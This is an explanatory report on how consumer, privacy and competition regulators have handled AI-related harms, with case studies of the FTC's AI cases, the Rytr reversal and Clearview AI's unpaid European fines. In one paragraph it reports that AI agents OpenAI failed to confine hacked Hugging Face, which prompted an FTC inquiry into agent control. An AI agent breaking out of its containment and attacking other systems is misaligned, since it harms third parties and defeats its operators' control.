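# How well consumer, privacy and competition regulators have policed harms from AI

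## The regulators, their laws and how to judge their record

Consumer regulators act against sellers who mislead or mistreat customers, privacy regulators against organisations that misuse personal information, and competition regulators against firms that fix prices or shut out rivals. Most regulators that have acted against companies over artificial intelligence (AI) used laws that predate modern AI.

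A general law applies to every business, whatever it sells. A special law is one that legislators wrote for AI, or for a single technology or use such as face recognition, companion chatbots or hiring software. Online safety law, which puts duties on platforms about illegal or harmful content, fits neither category. Legislators need to write new laws for AI only if they don't trust general law to deal with it.

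### Consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both consumer and competition law. Its main consumer protection tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness are separate charges with separate legal tests.

The FTC (1983) set out the deception test in a policy statement that its officials still cite. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The agency need not show that anyone was fooled. It looks at the overall impression, so small print may not correct a false headline, and it presumes that an express claim matters to buyers. When a company aims its message at children or the elderly, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it. It generally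 allows exaggeration that nobody takes seriously.

An AI case can easily fit this test. Workado sold a tool for spotting AI-written text. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, recounted in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that the FTC alleged the company advertised 98.3% accuracy while its own tests on non-academic writing showed 53.2%, roughly a coin flip. The bureau's lawyers could bring that complaint using only the advertisement and the test results, without a theory of AI.

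Unfairness is harder to prove because the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It does not require a false statement. If a shop's cameras wrongly match a customer's face to a suspected thief's, for example, the shop has told her nothing untrue, but she can hardly avoid an error she does not know about.

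The balancing leaves a lot of room for disagreement, as the FTC's case against Rytr showed. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed product reviews from very little input. In September 2024 the FTC charged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the service was likely to "pollute the marketplace" with fakes. The commissioners split three to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency set the order aside, although Congress had not changed the test. Mufarrige said the complaint had not alleged enough facts to show likely injury and had ignored the obvious benefits of AI.

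Other countries have close equivalents. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, judged by their effect on the average consumer. The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and unconscionable conduct.

### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK keeps its own version, the UK GDPR. Each country has a data protection authority to enforce the law, such as Italy's Garante, Ireland's Data Protection Commission or the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). When a case crosses borders within the EU, the authority in the country where the company has its main establishment usually leads.

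Data protection law applies only if the company handles personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The definition is broad enough to include a name on a public web page or a photograph of a recognisable face. A developer that copies large parts of the web to train a model will therefore collect personal data, even if it does not want to.

A company needs a legal basis to process personal data under the GDPR, which lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and "legitimate interests". A company that relies on legitimate interests must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not override its interest. It needs a further justification to process sensitive data, such as health data or biometric data used to identify someone.

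The company has a separate duty to tell people what it does with their data, why, and what rights they have. With some exceptions, this applies even when it got the data from someone else. It must also build safeguards into the system from the design stage onwards, assess the risks before starting any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights, and be able to demonstrate its compliance. A European authority can therefore find a breach because a company never did the assessment, without showing that anyone lost money, whereas under Section 5 the FTC has to show deception or injury.

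The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The FTC enforces narrower laws, such as those on children's data, and otherwise relies on Section 5, which is an awkward fit for privacy cases. Mufarrige argued that privacy is often a secondary feature of a product, so a company's statements about it may be less likely to be material than statements about price. On that view, a broken privacy promise is not automatically deceptive.

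### Competition law

Competition law has two central prohibitions. The first is on collusion, which means competitors may not agree to fix prices, divide up customers or otherwise stop competing. The regulator must prove some form of agreement or coordination. Identical prices are not enough, since two petrol stations can lawfully watch each other's signs and match prices. Software that sets prices for many competitors at once makes it difficult to tell lawful matching from collusion.

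The second prohibition is on abuse of dominance, which US lawyers call monopolisation. The regulator must define a market, show that the company has power over it, and show that the company used that power to exclude rivals or, in Europe, to exploit customers. Dominance itself is legal, so a firm that wins because it has the best model has done nothing wrong. In a young industry, defining the market can alone take years of argument.

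Regulators also review mergers. US law bars acquisitions that "may substantially lessen competition", and parties to large deals must notify the government and wait before closing. Few other general laws require a company to let the authorities review its plans before it acts.

### Who can fine, who can order and who can only recommend

Powers differ at least as much as legal tests do.

| Regulator | Can it fine? | Can it order changes? |
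|---|---|---|
| US FTC, consumer cases | Not for a first breach of Section 5 alone; courts can impose penalties for breaking an order or certain rules | Yes, after its own proceedings or a settlement; courts can grant injunctions |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Mostly through the Federal Court | Mostly through the Federal Court |
| EU data protection authorities | Yes, in nearly every member state: up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, including a ban on processing data |
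| UK ICO | Yes: up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | No | No; it recommends, and can ask the Federal Court for an order |
| European Commission, competition cases | Yes: up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Yes |

The US regulator, the FTC, is weaker than its reputation because a company usually faces no penalty for the conduct that first led to a complaint. According to an FTC (2025) memo on its powers, the agency issues a complaint, and the company either fights it before an administrative judge or signs a consent order, which binds it to certain conduct without an admission of liability. If the company later violates the final order, a federal court can impose a penalty for each violation.

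Some statutes and rules do carry penalties for a first violation, which is why Disney had to pay $10 million in a children's privacy case in 2025. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already found unlawful in a case against someone else. But the earlier case must have been litigated, so settling an AI case doesn't help the FTC seek penalties from other companies on this basis.

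The FTC once found it much easier to get refunds for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to court for an injunction, and for decades judges also ordered repayment under that section. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) called it the FTC's primary mechanism for obtaining money over first-time violations. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a payday loan case in which a lower court had ordered the lender, Scott Tucker, to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed that order because a power to seek a "permanent injunction" concerns future conduct, and Congress had put refunds in a different section, with conditions.

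The other route, Section 19, is slow. Unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC must first win its administrative case and wait for all appeals to end, then sue again and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, and some other statutes allow refunds directly. The agency's $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon was based on a law about online subscriptions. But for a plain Section 5 violation, the FTC now has much less leverage in settlement talks. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepted the ruling as correct and asked Congress to restore the power, and Mondaq's *FTC Oversight Hearing* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to do so.

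### Four questions for each case

A regulator's press release gives the allegation and the sum of money. Neither is a good measure of success, so judging a case requires answering four further questions.

The first test is coverage, meaning whether the law applied to the conduct at all. A regulator may choose an easy charge and leave the more serious harm alone, and a company may dispute that the regulator has any authority over it. The second is effect, meaning whether the company changed what it did or victims got anything back. An order can forbid a practice that the company had already dropped. The third is durability, meaning whether the result lasts. Courts may overturn orders, new leadership may withdraw them, and companies may simply not pay. Some orders contain a suspended judgment, a sum that the company need not pay, usually because it cannot, so it is clear from the start that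 most of the money will never arrive. The fourth is speed, which matters because AI products change within months, and a correct decision about a product that nobody uses any more protects few people.

The Rytr case shows why one question is not enough to judge a regulator's record. Someone counting enforcement actions in late 2024 would have recorded it as a success. However, the FTC first decided that the law covered Rytr's conduct and later reversed that position. The 2024 order had some force because it barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews, but it lasted only about a year. The complaint also came more than three years after Rytr began selling its service in April 2021.

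### What an enforcement record leaves out

The published cases give only a partial picture, mainly because they leave out deterrence. If a company's lawyers read about the Workado case and delete an accuracy claim from the company's website, consumers benefit but no record exists. The cases may therefore understate what the law achieves, and nobody knows by how much.

Much of the regulators' work is also done out of public view. FTC investigations are generally non-public until the agency brings a complaint, and those it drops may never become known. Regulators also send some warning letters privately. The FTC did announce the letters it sent to 13 data brokers in early 2026 about a law against passing Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, but those letters don't establish that the brokers broke the law.

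The opposite bias comes from harms that nobody reports. A job applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved. Complaints tend to come from people who can see that something went wrong, such as a customer who paid for a service that did not work. The shortage of cases about hidden scoring is therefore not evidence that it does little damage.

Settlements create a different problem. In a consent order, the company admits nothing and waives judicial review, so no court rules on whether the FTC's theory was right. Even a long series of settlements shows only that companies preferred not to fight. Politics also affects the number of cases. In April 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* reported that only two of the agency's five seats were filled, after President Trump had fired both Democratic commissioners and a Republican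 had left for another post. If the agency brings fewer cases under one chairman than another, the reason may be its priorities rather than the limits of the law.

### "No AI exemption"

The optimistic view of general law is that it already covers AI. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, joined three other federal agencies in promising to apply existing law to automated systems, and said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She repeated the line almost word for word in September 2024, when the FTC announced a group of AI cases.

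The principle that existing law applies to AI has been used to justify more enforcement. Ferguson has kept it, but also uses it to argue against new legislation. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reported that he promised Congress to use existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud, but did not want the FTC to oversee the technology as a whole. By September he was saying that this was not the time for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The FTC (2026) has gone further, arguing in a policy statement proposed in July that federal law overrides Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, traced the statement to a presidential executive order.

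General law can act before harm occurs, although sceptics say it acts only afterwards and only where the facts provide legal grounds. Merger review happens in advance, the GDPR requires safeguards from the design stage, and Section 5 covers practices that are merely likely to cause injury. Regulators can decline to use that last power, however, and the Rytr reversal suggests that the present FTC wants considerably more than the possibility of misuse before it acts.

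AI has no exemption from existing laws, but those laws may not cover every harm it causes. A deception case requires a misleading claim or omission, privacy law applies only to personal data, and a collusion case requires an agreement.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI failed to properly confine some AI agents, which hacked Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, covering the control of agents and the handling of consumer data. Ferguson holds that an agent is a tool and that companies are responsible for what their tools do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking law is harder to apply, because the main federal statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. The FTC need not prove such intent under Section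 5, but it will have to find either a misleading promise or an injury to consumers.

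## False claims about what AI products can do

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five cases against companies that sold AI products or used AI as a selling point. *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, lists the targets as DoNotPay, Rytr, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine.

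Three of the five were a type of fraud much older than AI, in which the seller promises people a profitable business of their own. FTC staff called them "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to *Rewriting Rytr*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith. In a typical case, Ascend, the FTC (2024) alleged that the operators charged clients tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on Amazon, Walmart and other platforms, made them spend tens of thousands more on stock, and took at least $25 million in all. The advertisements mentioned proprietary software and AI, but the case would have been just as strong if they hadn't.

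The FTC continued this kind of enforcement after its leadership changed in 2025. It finalised a settlement with accessiBe that it had negotiated under its previous leadership, then brought cases against Workado, Air AI and Cox Media Group. No commissioner voted against the orders in any of these cases or in the DoNotPay case.

### Claims without evidence

Advertisers in the United States must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that a company never ran proper tests, even if nobody knows exactly how well the product works.

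DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. According to FTC letters to people who had commented on the settlement, DoNotPay also claimed that it could find breaches of federal and state law on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer claim to replace a lawyer or any other provider of professional services, such as an accountant, unless it has evidence.

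accessiBe made a more precise promise, which was easier to disprove. It sold a plug-in that would supposedly make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. Fredrikson, a law firm, quoted one of the advertisements, which offered compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". The FTC alleged that on some sites the plug-in failed on basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of placing articles on other websites that looked like impartial reviews. The company agreed to pay $1 million, which the FTC said it might use for refunds, and under the FTC's final order it needs evidence before it promises compliance again. Refunds would go to the website owners who bought the plug-in. A blind visitor who could not use the menu was never accessiBe's customer.

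Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, had a similar problem. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that the tool did badly because its underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, while users were submitting marketing copy. The FTC's announcement attributed the 53% accuracy figure to independent testing, though Mufarrige later suggested it came from Workado's own tests. If the announcement is right, the company may have been careless rather than dishonest, but that distinction makes no difference to a deception charge.

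Workado must now hold reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, publish a description of that evidence on its website, and email its customers about the settlement. It did not have to pay anything and may keep selling the same detector if it stops exaggerating. In deception cases generally, the FTC can require a company to describe a bad product honestly, but not to improve it.

### Products that barely existed

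Air AI sold coaching, software and resale licences to small businesses from February 2023. Its main selling point was a "conversational AI" that could supposedly hold phone calls of up to 40 minutes, remember everything and do a salesperson's whole job without training. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), some customers never got access to it, and for those who did, it often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. One customer spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The AI read out parts of the script it was not supposed to say, hung up on people and made up answers, so he never showed it to the client.

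The more serious allegations were about money. Air AI charged between $15,000 and $30,000 for its basic package and up to $100,000 for a licence. Its salespeople told customers that they would earn this back within months or get a full refund. The FTC alleged that the company rarely paid those refunds, which would make the promise false however well the software worked. In August 2024 one of the owners told several customers that he and his partners were "completely out of cash", yet they continued to sell licences. Customers lost roughly $19 million.

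The FTC also accused Air AI of breaking two specific rules, on telemarketing and on the sale of business opportunities. This allowed it to ask a court for money directly, without the slow procedure that a Supreme Court ruling requires when a company has violated only Section 5. In 2026 the FTC announced a settlement that bans the operators from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, of which they have to pay $50,000.

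From 2023, Cox Media Group told small businesses that its "Active Listening" service could overhear conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, identify people who mentioned a relevant need, and target them with advertisements. "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," the company wrote on its website.

The FTC's *Complaint* of August 2026 alleges that the service Cox sold used no voice data at all. Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the business that had paid. When customers asked whether the service was legal, Cox told them that people had opted in by accepting the terms of service of their apps and devices. The FTC rejected that argument and added that collecting voice data on this basis would itself have violated Section 5 if the service had worked. Cox agreed to pay $880,000.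 MindSift, which supplied the service, and another marketing firm, 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each.

Section 5 easily covered all five cases. But most of the harm was to people who paid for something that did not work, which the FTC has dealt with for decades. The cases are therefore good evidence that AI companies cannot lie to their customers with impunity, but weak evidence that general law can handle problems specific to AI.

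### What the companies paid, and when

| Company | Sum ordered | Sum to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | $193,000 |
| accessiBe | $1 million | $1 million |
| Workado | None | None |
| Air AI | $18 million | $50,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | $930,000 | $930,000 |

The headline sums add up to about $20.1 million, but the companies only have to pay about $2.2 million. The whole difference comes from Air AI, whose operators have to pay less than 0.3% of the judgment against them. That payment is half the price of one of their most expensive licences, and it is to be shared among all their customers.

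A suspended judgment has some use. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026) notes that the suspension depends on the operators' sworn statements about their finances, so hiding assets would be risky. But if the money is gone, only earlier action could have saved it. The FTC sued in August 2025, two and a half years after the sales began and a year after the owner's email about having no cash.

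Cox was solvent, and its customers are in a much better position. *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight over fake AI* (2026), in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that the money was already in escrow when the FTC issued the final orders on 26 August 2026, and was due within eight days of the orders taking effect. The companies also had to supply customer records so that the FTC could repay all the buyers. But the same article says Active Listening ended around mid-2024, about two years before the orders could have stopped it. The orders are now useful for the refunds and for the threat of penalties, currently up to $53,088 per violation, if any of the firms makes similar false claims in the next 20 years.

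The FTC's announcements of these five orders give the amounts companies owe but not the amounts customers have received. For accessiBe, the agency said only that the money "may be used" for refunds.

The orders have lasted so far. Companies that settle do not appeal, and the current FTC has cited the DoNotPay case with approval. Orders are more vulnerable when companies contest them. In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a deceptive-advertising order that the FTC had issued through its in-house procedure against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. PPC Land doubts that the ruling threatens negotiated settlements, but the ruling could make the next company less willing to settle.

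### Australia and Italy

Australia's consumer authority can ask a court to penalise a first breach, which makes a big difference to how much companies pay. Trivago, a hotel comparison site, advertised that it would help people find the best price, but its ranking algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago per click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued in 2018 and won in the Federal Court in January 2020. Trivago appealed and lost, and in April 2022, more than three and a half years after the case began, the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. That is far more than the five American companies have to pay in total, although Trivago's misleading claim was about a much simpler algorithm.

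In October 2025 the same authority sued Microsoft, which had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. The authority alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to pay more or cancel, and showed a cheaper plan without Copilot only to those who began to cancel. The case therefore did not depend on how well Copilot worked. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds to customers who switched to the cheaper plan.

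The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, came closer to addressing a problem specific to AI. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case in January 2026, without a fine or a finding of a breach, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The case was resolved quickly and concerned a chatbot that was working normally. But a clearer warning doesn't make the answers more accurate, and it only helps people who read it and then check the answers.

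### Rytr, and what other people do with a tool

Nobody accused Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do. The FTC objected to the product because it could do what it offered.

Rytr sold a package of 43 writing tools, one of which drafted reviews. The user chose a tone, typed in a product name or a few keywords, and received up to three versions. For $29 a month, users could generate unlimited output. In one example from the FTC's complaint, the input was "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection". The software produced a review and made up two details, that the reviewer was a roofer and that they had used the company for over two years.

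The FTC counted 24 Rytr subscribers who had each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews, and 114 who had each generated more than 1,000. The agency charged Rytr with unfairness and with providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception.

That charge rests on a doctrine from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers.

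Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted the doctrine but argued that it did not cover Rytr. He said it applies to suppliers of things that are deceptive in themselves or have no real use except breaking the law, and to suppliers of misleading sales material. If a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, he argued, the FTC must show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. Otherwise the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable. He compared the case to the Betamax case, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a video recorder as illegal just because people could copy films with it. Ferguson said he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use, but the FTC had not identified a single fake review that anyone had published.

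Holyoak (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the unfairness charge had the same gap. She said the FTC had assumed that users posted the drafts unedited, and had ignored the benefits to honest reviewers. For example, a draft about dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the user that her own dog had started to shed more. Holyoak also objected to the FTC using settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies read those settlements and change their behaviour.

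Some of these objections have good replies. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, told the FTC that people were likely to use the service to produce fraudulent reviews quickly. Truth in Advertising (2024), which campaigns against misleading marketing, also backed the case and argued that fake reviews were making markets less efficient. The FTC made the strongest point itself, in a letter to other consumer groups. The tool wrote detailed reviews from almost no input, so the details could not reflect a real customer's experience and the reviews would be fake if anyone posted them. The comparison with pencils fails here because a pencil does not make up false details for its user.

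The numbers are also hard to explain innocently, since nobody has 10,000 real product experiences to write about. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the heavy users' drafts seemed likely to be fake if used. The main disagreement is therefore whether a company that can see those numbers in its own records has "reason to know" what its customers are doing.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool generated reviews, because it decided that the facts in the complaint did not show a violation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC said the usage figures were the closest the complaint came to showing knowledge. It found them insufficient because nothing in the complaint showed that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews to deceive people. The FTC also rejected the unfairness charge and concluded that an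 order without a violation cannot protect consumers and must burden innovation.

The first part of this reasoning is fairly convincing, because the FTC should have looked for at least one published fake review before banning a product. A search of review sites for text from Rytr's heaviest users might have found plenty. The conclusion is weaker, because the complaint's flaws don't mean the product was harmless, and the FTC cited no new evidence about what customers had done with the reviews they generated.

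The process was also one-sided. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, to change or drop those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Setting aside the Rytr order was the first result of that review, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action*. Rytr agreed to the change, and both remaining FTC commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for it.

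Lawyers have read the FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order as a change in what the agency will pursue. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift from policing tools to policing conduct. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it brings an unfairness case.

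The Cox case helps show when the present FTC will act against an AI company. Five months after clearing Rytr, the same two commissioners charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, because those firms had given Cox false sales material to use on its customers. They also said that a working version of Active Listening would have been illegal. The present FTC will therefore act against a company for what it says about its AI and for what it does to people with it. It is very reluctant to act over what customers might do with the AI, unless the company knows about the misuse or the product has no honest use.

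Rytr had already withdrawn its review tool when the FTC announced the case, but it is now free to bring the tool back. If it does, the FTC can still pursue the people who post fake reviews, but it will have to find each of them and prove the reviews are false. A single order against Rytr could have cut off hundreds of heavy users at once.

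## Clearview AI and the limits of national fines

Clearview AI is an American company that sells a search engine for faces. Privacy regulators in at least seven countries have ruled against it, and those with the power to fine have ordered it to pay more than €100 million in total. It appears to have paid none of that. The countries' privacy laws covered what Clearview did, but the rulings have made little difference to the people in its database.

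### How Clearview finds a face

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), a British tribunal ruling, describes how the product works. Programs called crawlers search public web pages for pictures of faces and copy each one with some related data. An algorithm then measures the face and turns it into a list of numbers called a facial vector. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the system calculates its vector, looks for close matches in the database and returns them in a report.

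The officer may learn much more than a name, because the report links to the pages where Clearview found the pictures. These pages can reveal the person's relationships, politics and religion, as Hamilton (2026) explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a US appeal court opinion.

Clearview's database held about three billion images by early 2020 and about ten billion by October 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) puts the current figure at more than 60 billion.

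Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. In the UK, at least five law enforcement bodies tried the system and ran 721 searches, according to the law firm Linklaters. Clearview then left the British market, and its American customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

### Why European law forbids it

Clearview needs a legal basis under the GDPR to copy people's photographs, even public ones. It cannot rely on consent, because it never asks and usually doesn't know whose face it has collected. Its only plausible alternative is legitimate interests, which the French data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected. People who post a holiday picture for friends and perhaps strangers to see do not expect a company to make their face searchable by the police. Clearview would also need a further justification because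 facial vectors are biometric data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK's ICO also found failings on transparency and individual rights.

Clearview can reply that it copies only publicly visible material and that police use the results to solve serious crimes. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted that the database has helped to solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. In Canada, an Alberta judge held in 2025 that the province's privacy law breached freedom of expression by restricting the use of public information too tightly. However, the benefits to policing come from searches for particular suspects or victims, whereas Clearview collects everybody's face in advance, and police will never have a reason to look for most of them.

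### The orders and the bill

| Country | Year | Fine | What the authorities ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2021 | None | Stop collecting, destroy existing images |
| Canada | 2021 | None | Stop and delete (orders from Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia; the federal commissioner could only recommend) |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| UK | 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop and delete |
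| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for not showing compliance with the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million for continuing |

The fines within the EU add up to €95.7 million, and the British fine brings the total to roughly €104 million. There is no public record of Clearview paying any of it. In Britain it owes nothing until its appeals end.

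Some of these authorities acted fairly quickly. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, traces several of the fines to complaints made in May 2021, and the Italian, British, Greek and French decisions all followed within 18 months. Clearview has no office in the EU, so no single authority leads on its case and each can issue its own order. This makes Clearview's position worse in theory, but each authority spent its own time and money establishing much the same facts, and none had anything to seize.

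### The British litigation

The ICO investigated Clearview jointly with its Australian counterpart and first proposed a fine of more than £17 million, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2022 it fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete the data it already held. Clearview appealed, and the case has gone through two tribunals and reached the Court of Appeal. So far the judges have considered only whether the ICO had the power to act.

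The UK GDPR can apply to a company with no British office if the company offers goods or services to people in the UK or if its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour. Clearview had left the British market, so the ICO had to rely on the monitoring condition. Clearview argued that it did not monitor anyone and that the law exempted it anyway because its customers were foreign governments. The law firm Travers Smith noted that Clearview had already made a similar argument about jurisdiction to the Italian authority, which rejected it.

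The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's customers monitored people's behaviour and that the company's own work was related to that monitoring. But data protection law does not govern what foreign governments do, and the tribunal extended that exemption to Clearview as their supplier.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. The exemption covers "an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". The three judges held that this means only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, such as national security. Clearview is a private company, so it could not rely on its customers' exemption. According to Ashfords, the judges also thought the lower tribunal had been too vague about who those customers were, since some were private organisations.

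A ruling for Clearview on this point would have created a loophole. Tom West of Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, said in the group's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that such a ruling would have let security agencies outsource intrusive work to companies beyond the law's reach.

The Upper Tribunal also went further than the lower tribunal by finding that Clearview itself was monitoring people. Clearview had argued that monitoring requires some element of watchfulness. The judges agreed instead with the ICO's barrister, who compared the database to a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors the guests even if nobody is looking at the screen, because someone can check the recording later. Clearview gathers pictures of the same person from different times and places, and some show what the person was doing, such as drinking, smoking or attending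 a sports match. The judges said that even if Clearview were not monitoring anyone, its work would still be "related to" its customers' monitoring, and that would be enough.

This broad reading matters to other AI companies. Slaughter and May suggests that scraping the web to train AI may now also count as monitoring. That is possible, but the tribunal treated the purpose of the collection as important. Clearview stores faces so that its customers can look up individuals. The ICO would have a harder case against a developer who copies web pages to teach a model to write.

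The Upper Tribunal sent the dispute back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Before that decision, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission on 19 December 2025 to appeal on jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) drew on Privacy International's written argument to set out the three issues before the judges: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. Privacy International argued that Clearview must lose if the court finds that it monitors behaviour itself, because the company does not claim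 a state exemption for its own activities. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The claim has some basis. Clearview generally doesn't know who the people in its database are or where they live, so it has no simple way to pick out British residents. Deleting everyone who might be British could mean deleting many other people's data too. But the company chose to collect faces without knowing whose they were, and it would be odd if that choice protected it from the order.

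If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, more than four years after the fine, for the first ruling on whether Clearview broke the law. Litigation like this is expensive for a regulator. Six barristers from one set of chambers appeared in the Court of Appeal (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*). Slaughter and May finds it unsurprising that the ICO has since settled with two other companies, Advanced and Capita, rather than risk long appeals.

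### Collecting a fine from abroad

Clearview has no office, staff or known assets in any of the European countries that fined it, so those countries would have to go to an American court to collect the fines. If Clearview had an office in Paris, the French state could take the money from its bank account.

American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, has a statute that lets courts enforce many foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines. A customer who won damages in London might therefore be able to collect them in New York, but the ICO could not collect a fine there. Formally serving the papers on Clearview in the United States does not by itself create a duty under American law to pay.

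Even if an American court enforced the European fines, regulators might not collect much money. In a separate US case, a retired judge who had seen Clearview's accounts said the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The European fines total about half of the $225 million that Clearview was estimated to be worth in January 2024.

The orders have had some effect on where Clearview does business. Silicon UK's *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* pointed out that the orders strictly limit its ability to sell outside the United States, even if regulators cannot collect the fines. Regulators can also punish local customers, whose offices and budgets are within their reach. Sweden's authority fined the country's own police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. European police are therefore now less likely to search the database for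 people in their own countries. But those people's pictures may well still be in it, and American agencies can search for them. The database has grown about sixfold since October 2021, shortly before the first fine.

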